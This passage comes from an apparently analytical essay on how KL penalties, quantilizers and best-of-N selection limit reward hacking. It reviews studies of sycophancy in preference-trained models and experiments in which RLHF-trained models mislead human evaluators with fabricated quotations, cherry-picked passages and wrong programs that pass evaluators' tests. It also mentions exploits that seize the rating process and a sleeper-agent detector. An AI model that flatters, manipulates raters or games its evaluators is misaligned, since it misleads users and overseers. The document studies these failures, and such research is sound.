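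The formula doesn't cap how much more likely an answer can become. Suppose people use a certain manipulation once in a million answers, and it scores 1.5 points more than every other answer, with the others all tied. The reward model then predicts that a rater would prefer the manipulation 82% of the time. If β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the manipulation's odds by the exponential of 15, or about 3.3 million, so the ideal trained model uses it roughly three-quarters of the time.

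### One manipulation under three limits

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and best-of-100 each use the same manipulation at most once in 10,000 answers.

For a KL budget, sort all possible answers into two groups, those that manipulate and those that don't. The cheapest way to make manipulation more common is to scale up every answer in one group by the same factor and scale down every answer in the other. If p is the base probability of manipulation and a is the new one, the divergence is then

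KL = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

If p is one in a million and a is 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × ln(760,000), or 10.29, and the second is almost exactly 0.24 × ln(0.24), or −0.34, for a total of 9.95 nats. Raising a to 0.77 brings the total to 10.10, so a budget of 10 nats allows the model to manipulate about 76% of the time. That budget is realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in one of their writing tasks.

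The comparison is a little unfair because the table gives all three methods the same divergence, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

| Method | Most frequent manipulation possible at 4.6 nats | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 (q = 1/100) | 2.2% (q = 1/22,000) |
| Best-of-N | 1 in 3,700 (N = 271) | 5.8% (N = 60,000) |
| KL budget alone | 38% | 76% |

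A quantilizer makes everything it keeps likelier by the same factor. A KL limit constrains only the average divergence, so one kind of answer can account for nearly all of the divergence allowed. Because the divergence is measured on a logarithmic scale, an answer that has become 760,000 times likelier counts as just 13.5 nats in that average each time the model gives it.

For the same reason, rarity offers little protection. Under a 10-nat budget, a manipulation that people use once in a billion answers can still reach a probability of 52%, and one they use once in 10^20 answers, which presumably means never, can reach 23%. By contrast, a quantilizer's ceiling falls in direct proportion to the base probability.

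Cohen and colleagues value KL divergence for keeping unlikely disasters unlikely, but it does so only if the budget is small enough. Keeping the probability of the one-in-a-million manipulation below one in 10,000 with a KL budget alone would require a budget of less than 0.0004 nats, which leaves almost no room for training to change anything. Their case for KL divergence over other measures is stronger. Total variation distance, for instance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Even if the base policy were perfect, a limit of 0.1 on that distance would let an AI act 10% of the time in a way no human ever would, which a KL budget of any size would rule out.

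These KL figures are worst cases. A model with many honest ways to raise its score might use the allowed divergence on those. But if the limit relies on the proxy to reward honest improvement more than manipulation, it provides no protection when the proxy is wrong, which is the main case people want it for.

### Limits on each step

The discussion so far has covered single actions. A long conversation consists of many actions, and a limit on how far each one departs from human behaviour can still allow a very large departure over the whole conversation.

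Suppose an assistant sends 20 messages to someone who is deciding whether to sell a house. A human adviser would include a slightly one-sided remark in favour of selling in each message with probability one half, independently of the others. No single remark would seem odd, but the adviser would slant all 20 messages towards selling only about once in a million conversations. If a rule lets the assistant make any message up to twice as likely as a human would, it can slant all 20 in every conversation, because the doubling compounds over 20 messages to a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576.

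Each message in a twenty-message conversation could become at most 1.26 times as likely (the twentieth root of 100) if the whole conversation is to become at most 100 times as likely. A quantilizer working message by message would then discard only the worst-scoring fifth of what a human might write, and would barely differ from an imitator. Quantilizing whole conversations instead keeps the original bound, but requires the agent to compare complete plans, including everything the other person might say.

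Not all harm compounds like this. If each one-sided remark did a small amount of damage and these amounts added up, doubling every remark's probability would only double the expected total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by making an assumption of this kind. The unknown harm enters as a penalty added to the reward at each step, which lets an agent compute a good policy in a reasonable time. The assumption suits careless errors fairly well but suits manipulation badly, because a persuasive campaign often works by combining remarks that are harmless separately.

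Probability ratios multiply across steps, so KL divergences add. Cohen and colleagues note that the divergence over a language model's whole lifetime equals the expected sum of its divergences at each step. A seemingly strict allowance of half a nat per message adds up to 10 nats over 20 messages, which is enough for the 76% figure above. They therefore define their limit over everything the AI will ever do, rather than over each answer.

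### When the rating error has a heavy tail

All the KL figures so far concern how often a manipulation occurs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks at the true reward instead, and describes a case where no KL limit, however tight, protects it at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proxy reward is modelled as the true reward plus an error. The result depends on how quickly the chance of a large error falls as its size increases. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential decay, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a single extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones. Human height is light-tailed.

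Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, and we adjust the model so that answers scoring above a high threshold t appear with probability g/t, for some fixed g. Because each of these answers scores more than t, they raise the average score by about g or more. The model's divergence from the base policy is at most roughly (g/t) × ln(1/s), where s is the base policy's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/s) grows more slowly than t, so as t increases, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at about g or more.

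Suppose the base policy's chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. With t at 1,000, a model that raises the share of answers above t from one in a billion to 1% gains at least 10 points on average, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. With t at a million, it needs only one such answer in 100,000 to gain at least 10 points, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With t at a billion, one such answer in a million adds at least 1,000 points, and the divergence is 0.00005 nats. So a model's average proxy reward can be arbitrarily high under any nonzero limit on KL divergence.

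The true reward hardly changes. In the last example, the model writes what the base policy would have written 999,999 times in a million, and the one remaining answer greatly raises its average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the base policy's as the divergence approaches zero. The enormous scores must then come from error in the scoring. An answer that gives the model control of the rating process would be a natural source of such errors, because the model could then set the score to any value.

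The theorem guarantees that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that under a KL penalty the divergence may well grow instead of shrinking, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about fixed KL budgets, under which a model can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and may give up some ordinary quality to do so.

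A bounded reward prevents the unlimited gain, and any rating scale with a top mark is bounded. But bounding the reward causes a problem when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Limits like the quantilizer's work better for heavy-tailed rewards. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a setting α. As α approaches 1, the measure becomes KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer has become more likely. A quantilizer limits that factor. The setting α = 2 is closely related to the chi-squared limits in a later section. They proved that for any α above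 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-N also avoids unlimited gains for these rewards, and its gain grows only as a power of ln N.

The best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence gives no probability to answers that score below some threshold, and scales the probability of each answer above it according to how far above it scores. As α increases, this distance matters less. As α approaches infinity, the policy scales the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor and becomes a quantilizer.

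A cap on harm doesn't guarantee that the selected answers are good. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random from the answers scoring above a high threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the rating error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to what the base policy achieves as the threshold rises, because almost all of the highest scores are due to error. Under these conditions, a quantilizer with a tiny q would increase the possible harm without raising the average true reward beyond the base policy's level.

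### When the penalty works

*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives three conditions under which training with a KL penalty improves the true reward. Both the true reward and the error must be light-tailed, the error must be independent of the true reward, and the true reward must have no upper limit. If these conditions hold, the expected true reward of the ideal trained model grows without limit as developers reduce β and let the model move further from the base policy.

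In the simplest case, the true reward and the error follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a divergence of 10 nats, the ideal trained model improves its average proxy score by 6.3 points. Half of that gain, about 3.2 points, is real improvement, and the rest is error.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result from Starling on random tokens. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would score extremely highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of answers would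 mean diverging from the chat model by 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

That is reassuring about those two models, and Zhang and colleagues also find that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them artificially in one set of experiments and attack the reward model in another. But Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, and neither result is much evidence about an overseer facing a system capable enough to look for extreme errors on purpose.

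Independence is the more doubtful condition. It requires that the rater's mistakes be unrelated to how good the answer is. Suppose raters judge very good and very bad answers accurately but make large, random mistakes about middling ones. Their ratings are right on average for every kind of answer, and the errors are light-tailed. Yet if the mistakes vary enough, nearly all the highest scores will go to middling answers that raters happened to overrate, and stronger selection will never raise quality above the top of the middling range. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) tries to analyse the problem without assuming independence.

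Gao and co-workers found in experiments that true reward fell under heavy optimisation, even though reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between the reward model's error and the true reward explains this. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Approval hacking would usually violate independence too, because an answer that relies on manipulating the rater often wouldn't have won on its merits.

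### Which manipulations the guarantees cover

The useful guarantee is a cap on how many times likelier any behaviour can be from the AI than from the trusted humans, so it protects best against behaviour that is rare among those humans. Suppose the cap is 100. If one in a trillion human answers would attack the reader's computer, at most one in ten billion of the AI's would. A clever fraud that people attempt once in 10,000 answers could appear in 1% of the AI's. If people do something at least once in a hundred answers, the AI could do it every time, and everyday flattery is much more common than that.

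The caps also apply to rates, and a popular assistant answers far more questions than any person. At one manipulation per 10,000 answers, a system that gives ten million answers a day could manipulate people 1,000 times a day, compared with 10 times for the humans it imitates over the same number of answers.

The KL penalty in RLHF provides no cap of this kind. Best-of-N selection does provide one for each separate answer, with no further design work. That cap doesn't extend to a whole conversation if the system selects each reply separately. With N = 16, two replies allow a 256-fold rise in probability, and five allow about a million-fold.

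## Why choosing by approval amplifies ordinary human flattery

Restricting an AI to human-like actions does little to prevent flattery, because the restriction works best against rare behaviour and people flatter often, sometimes for kind reasons. *I Like the Food You Made!*, an article on overly positive feedback, describes an experiment in which people assessed a badly written essay. They were more likely to inflate their assessment if they had learned that the writer had recently been through a difficult time.

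People tend to approve of those who flatter others. In two studies with a total of 886 participants, *Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025) found that participants judged people who gave kind but false feedback to be more moral than people who gave honest feedback. They still preferred honest feedback for themselves and for others in general, but were more willing to choose a kind liar for someone who takes criticism badly.

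People show the same habits in written advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared people's answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with answers from eight language models. About 22% of the human answers offered reassurance and sympathy without criticism, compared with 76% of the models' answers on average. The human answers accepted the questioner's assumptions without challenge 60% of the time, and the models' answers did so 90% of the time on average. Reassurance is sometimes the right answer, so these figures overstate flattery in the strict sense.

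The models reassured people far more often than humans did, but a KL limit would do little to prevent this. By the two-group formula in the previous section, a model can go from reassuring people 22% of the time to 76% with a divergence of 0.66 nats per answer, a small fraction of what Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues worked out how far training on ratings should move any behaviour. They began with the ideal trained model under a KL penalty, which multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Write s for 1/β, the strength of the optimisation, and let g be 1 for an answer that flatters and 0 for one that doesn't. The trained model's rate of flattery is then the base policy's average of g × exp(sr), divided by Z, which is the base policy's average of exp(sr). Subtracting the base policy's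 own rate of flattery gives

change in rate = Cov(g, exp(sr)) / Z

Training makes flattery more common when the covariance is positive and rarer when it is negative. The covariance is positive when flattering answers tend to have a higher exp(sr) than the base policy's other answers. The formula holds for any behaviour and any reward, however human-like the answers are.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

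change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's rate of flattery, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(sr) over its flattering and its other answers.

Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers flatter, flattering answers score 1, all others score 0, and the strength is 2. Then m₀ is 1, m₁ is e², or 7.39, and Z is 0.9 + 0.739, or 1.64. The change is 0.09 × 6.39 / 1.64, or 0.35, so flattery rises from 10% to 45%. The divergence from the base policy is only 0.41 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a policy that always flatters. To keep flattery below 20% in this example, the KL budget would have to be about 0.04 nats, which would leave very little room for useful training.

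The factor p(1 − p) measures how undecided the base policy is, and it is largest when p is one half. With the same reward and strength, a base policy that flatters half the time ends up flattering 88% of the time. For a base policy that has learned the facts and corrects the user 999 times in 1,000, the rate of flattery rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge effectively avoids the amplification. That is true at moderate strength, but with β at 0.1, which makes the strength 10, the rate for this second policy would rise from 0.1% to 96%.

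When optimisation is weak, the change in flattery is approximately s times the covariance between flattery and the reward. Flattery then increases if flattering answers score higher on average than the others. Comparing averages can fail under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose flattering answers always score 1, while one frank answer in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. Frank answers average 0.05, so weak optimisation favours flattery, which rises from 10% to 14% of answers at a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 2, flattery falls to 0.4%, because the ideal trained model has shifted almost entirely to the few frank answers that score 5. If a few flattering answers had very high scores instead, strong optimisation would favour flattery.

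Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule:

change in rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it. With ten draws, this is about 0.2% for an answer with the median score and 91% for one at the 99th percentile, so selection amplifies whatever is common among the top-scoring answers. The adviser whose rate of flattery rose from 10% to 65% is the extreme case, in which every flattering reply outscores every frank one. Best-of-N caps harm at N times the base rate, but that doesn't help here because ten times 10% is 100%.

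### How raters' preferences enter the reward

The theorem does not establish whether real rewards favour flattery. Shapira and colleagues trace any such tendency to raters' comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. They average the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer over all such pairs. If the reward model's formula can fit the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If the fit is imperfect, the reward still favours agreement as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

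Flattering answers can win most comparisons with frank ones and still have negative average log odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers beat frank ones 70% of the time, and the tenth is so gushing that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Flattery then wins 63% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds are −0.16, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce it. At an optimisation strength of 2, however, flattery would rise from 10% to 35% of answers, because training would remove the gushing answers and favour the more successful flattery.

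Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

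If raters choose the flattering answer only 56% of the time, its reward is 0.24 units higher than the other answer's. With β at 0.1, this difference raises flattery from 10% to 55% in the ideal trained model.

Later work supports this kind of bias but suggests that it is uneven. Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets reward sycophantic answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences and finds that the preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average. However, ties are common, and the largest margins often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with human judges. The models favored jargon and vagueness far more than the judges did, but favored agreeable answers about as much. This suggests that reward models learn the preference for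 agreement from raters and don't add much to it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that agree with a user's belief, even if they don't share it, because supportive answers feel better to them. Alternatively, raters may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models. If they are right, an assistant trained on its own users' ratings would be especially prone to flattery.

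They also tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, which are based on the trivia and reasoning datasets TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA. In some questions the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

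The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply. Some of the gap may reflect style, since a model told to be supportive may also sound warmer or more assured. The researchers didn't control for this.

They then split the questions by which kind of answer the reward model scored higher, and ran best-of-N selection on a separate Llama 3 model trained only on demonstrations. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. The same model was more sycophantic overall after training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers normally combine with a KL penalty.

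### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Sharma and colleagues found mixed results in one of the first studies to follow sycophancy during optimisation. They used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on human and AI judgements. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 draws made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. This method has no KL penalty, but with 32 draws the KL divergence from the earlier model can't exceed 2.5 nats. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. It is unclear whether a KL penalty limited that training. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

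Another of their tests shows how much the starting model matters. They told a model to agree persuasively with common misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers per question and kept the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An idealised judge that always preferred the truth still chose one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

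Newer studies can examine each training stage separately because some developers release the model from every stage. Many of these models go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO's formula comes from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, so it has a built-in KL penalty, with the model before DPO as the base policy.

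*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a variant called APO. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third adapts Cheng and colleagues' measures of how much a model protects the user's self-image.

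| Test | Model | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Sides with stated opinions | SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| | OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
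| | OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| | Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in another four. Training models to imitate demonstrations had much larger effects on the second and third tests. OLMo 3's biggest late rise, nearly 12 points in siding with stated opinions, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that used answers a program can check and no human raters.

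Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, but their analysis of the training data suggests that it does add some pressure towards sycophancy. In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data were more strongly associated with an internal signature of sycophancy than the rejected ones were. Stronger language models that had already been through preference training also wrote many of the demonstrations, so the flattery in those demonstrations may come partly from earlier rounds of selection by approval.

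In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of DPO on the same OLMo 3 model. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, such as telling the model to admit its mistake. The model changed to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after. Yang and colleagues used open-ended questions and objections that escalated to false citations. On this harder test, the model gave way most of the time even before DPO, which may have left less room for an increase.

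The OLMo 3 result didn't depend on raters who like flattery. In half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer was simply the one from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer was the one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought this down to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result.

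The covariance theorem helps explain this. If the large model's answer is always labeled the better one, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the large model's probability of writing an answer and the small model's. Giving in then earns a high reward because the large model does it more often than the small one, even though nobody has approved of it.

Six other preference-training methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, don't compare the model with a fixed reference, so sycophancy rose both with and without a built-in penalty for departing from one. But DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose developers had GPT-4 choose between answers from many models.

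Studies disagree partly because they treat leaning towards a suggested answer and giving up a correct answer when challenged as the same behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families. All the pretrained models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if a professor had suggested it than if an unreliable stranger had. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models with usable results mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version did.

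Models trained only on demonstrations already gave in to users' objections in this way. In Tülu 3, the tendency was strongest at that stage and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. When the user's objection named a different answer, models with any further training switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also place the change after pretraining. They tried seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier reply. Four of five pretrained models switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as often as their released versions. The exception, Qwen 2.5, switched more often before the later training than after it, possibly because its pretraining text included material written by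 assistant-style models. The released models went through different kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. The results also conflict somewhat with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that a suggested answer changed pretrained models' answers more often than those of later versions.

The broadest survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. Huang and Cai gave each model a moral question, wrote its first verdict for it, and measured how much more likely it was to reverse that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most models already gave way to disagreement before any post-training. In OLMo 3, the effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added instruction-style text to the pretraining data.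 Later training, which in many models included DPO, with its built-in KL penalty, raised the average effect in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

But the later training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. The questions the pretrained model gave way on predicted little of the released model's pattern, whereas those it gave way on after DPO predicted most of it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that rewards favour agreement on some questions and correction on others. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a third of questions and less so on the rest, with little change in its average sycophancy.

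These studies support the claim that choosing by approval can amplify flattery, but not the popular view that human approval is the main source of sycophancy. Preference training amplifies agreement where the reward favours it and reduces it elsewhere. The KL penalty built into DPO didn't prevent large increases in sycophancy. The base policy has often already learned sycophancy from demonstrations before preference training starts, so staying close to that policy preserves the behaviour.

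### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that targets flattery directly. When a question contains a false belief, training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common is

λ = max(0, (1/s) ln(m₁/m₀))

In the 10% example, the penalty is half the logarithm of 7.39, or 1. This cancels the extra unit that flattery earned, so flattery stays at 10%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of RLHF. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what training otherwise achieved. The penalty is zero on questions where the reward already favours correcting the false belief.

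Calculating a separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps the average steady. They haven't tested the correction in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The penalty requires a program that detects when a question contains a false belief and when an answer endorses it. People often imply their beliefs through what they leave out, and an answer can endorse a belief just by not disputing it. Training against an unreliable detector could teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses, which would be approval hacking with the detector in place of the overseer.

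The correction also reduces flattery only to the base policy's level. After training on demonstrations, OLMo 3 already sided with users' stated opinions 80% of the time, and a penalty designed to prevent any increase would have left that rate unchanged.

### Demonstrations from people who don't flatter

Defenders of human-likeness constraints can reply that these models imitate the wrong people. Christiano's Hugh has little reason to flatter himself, and developers could look for demonstrators who reliably correct mistakes. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* offers some evidence that such people exist. It cites a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, who told fewer than two lies a day on average. Half of all the lies came from 5% of them, so leaving out the most frequent liars would remove a large share of the lies. But people may not count tactful praise as lying, and an otherwise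 honest person may inflate feedback out of compassion. Developers would therefore have to select demonstrators for frankness, not just good character.

The demonstrations would also need to include situations that tempt people to flatter, such as a user who shares a bad poem or insists on a wrong answer. Leaving out bad examples isn't enough. Of the roughly 260,000 examples in the OLMo 3 preference data, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact. None showed the assistant wrongly giving in, but the model still learned to do so.

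Their results also suggest that it matters who writes the demonstrations, even when the text looks harmless. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasting them with rejected ones, still increased sycophancy, though less than half as much as DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples from the preference data had little effect. If a developer has a sycophantic model write the demonstrations and then filters out visible flattery, the model trained on them may therefore still pick up the habit. Paying frank people to write the demonstrations would be safer but much more expensive.

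Even if a base policy copied frank people perfectly, later optimisation would need a cap like the one best-of-N sampling imposes, because optimisation limited only by a KL penalty can still make rare flattery common.

The other option is to have the same frank people do the rating. If they don't reward flattery, it no longer covaries positively with approval, so optimising for approval should not increase it, however loose the constraint. This would probably reduce flattery more than tightening the constraint. But a frank rater can still share a user's misconception, and will then honestly prefer the answer that confirms it.

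## Experiments in which trained models mislead their evaluators

Anyone who knows the facts can usually recognise a flattering answer. Persuasive errors are harder to study because the researcher has to know that an answer is wrong while the evaluator doesn't. Experiments therefore use questions that someone has already answered carefully, and give evaluators too little time to answer them as carefully.

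In an early precedent from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that learned to copy despite a KL penalty. The raters' shortcut mostly led them to the right verdict in that case. Later experiments studied cases where a shortcut leads evaluators to accept something false.

### Two imitators trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Their design is close to the early proposal because both starting models were imitators. For question answering, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they tuned a DeepSeek model of similar size to imitate reference solutions to about 2,100 problems. They then used reinforcement learning to push each imitator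 towards answers a human evaluator would probably approve.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which averages 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

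The researchers tried three rewards. The first was a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The second was a general reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The third was for programming, where they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

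People then judged the results. For question answering, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them which model had written an answer.

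| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

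The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes per question in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones (71%, 76% and 90% in the three set-ups). The programming result is the least certain statistically, with only 10 evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

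### How the wrong answers became convincing

The models made up evidence both before and after training, but training made it more convincing. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. In one case after training, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a fabricated quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which is harder to catch than fabrication because a check of the passage would find them.

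The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, and its fallacies were subtler. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by supporting the other, or made an obvious mistake about cause and effect. After training, evaluators were more often completely confident that a wrong argument was right.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. For one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator accepted the trained model's program and rejected the starting model's. The trained model also avoided the kind of code that evaluators checked first, such as expressions likely to read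 past the end of a list.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs passed. The reward during training depended only on two tests, not on readability, so the tangled code may have been a side effect of training rather than deliberate obfuscation.

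Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent has a distinct internal state for writing bad code on purpose, which the RLHF-trained model lacks because it only learned which kinds of answer score well.

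### Rewarding the right answer instead

To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards.

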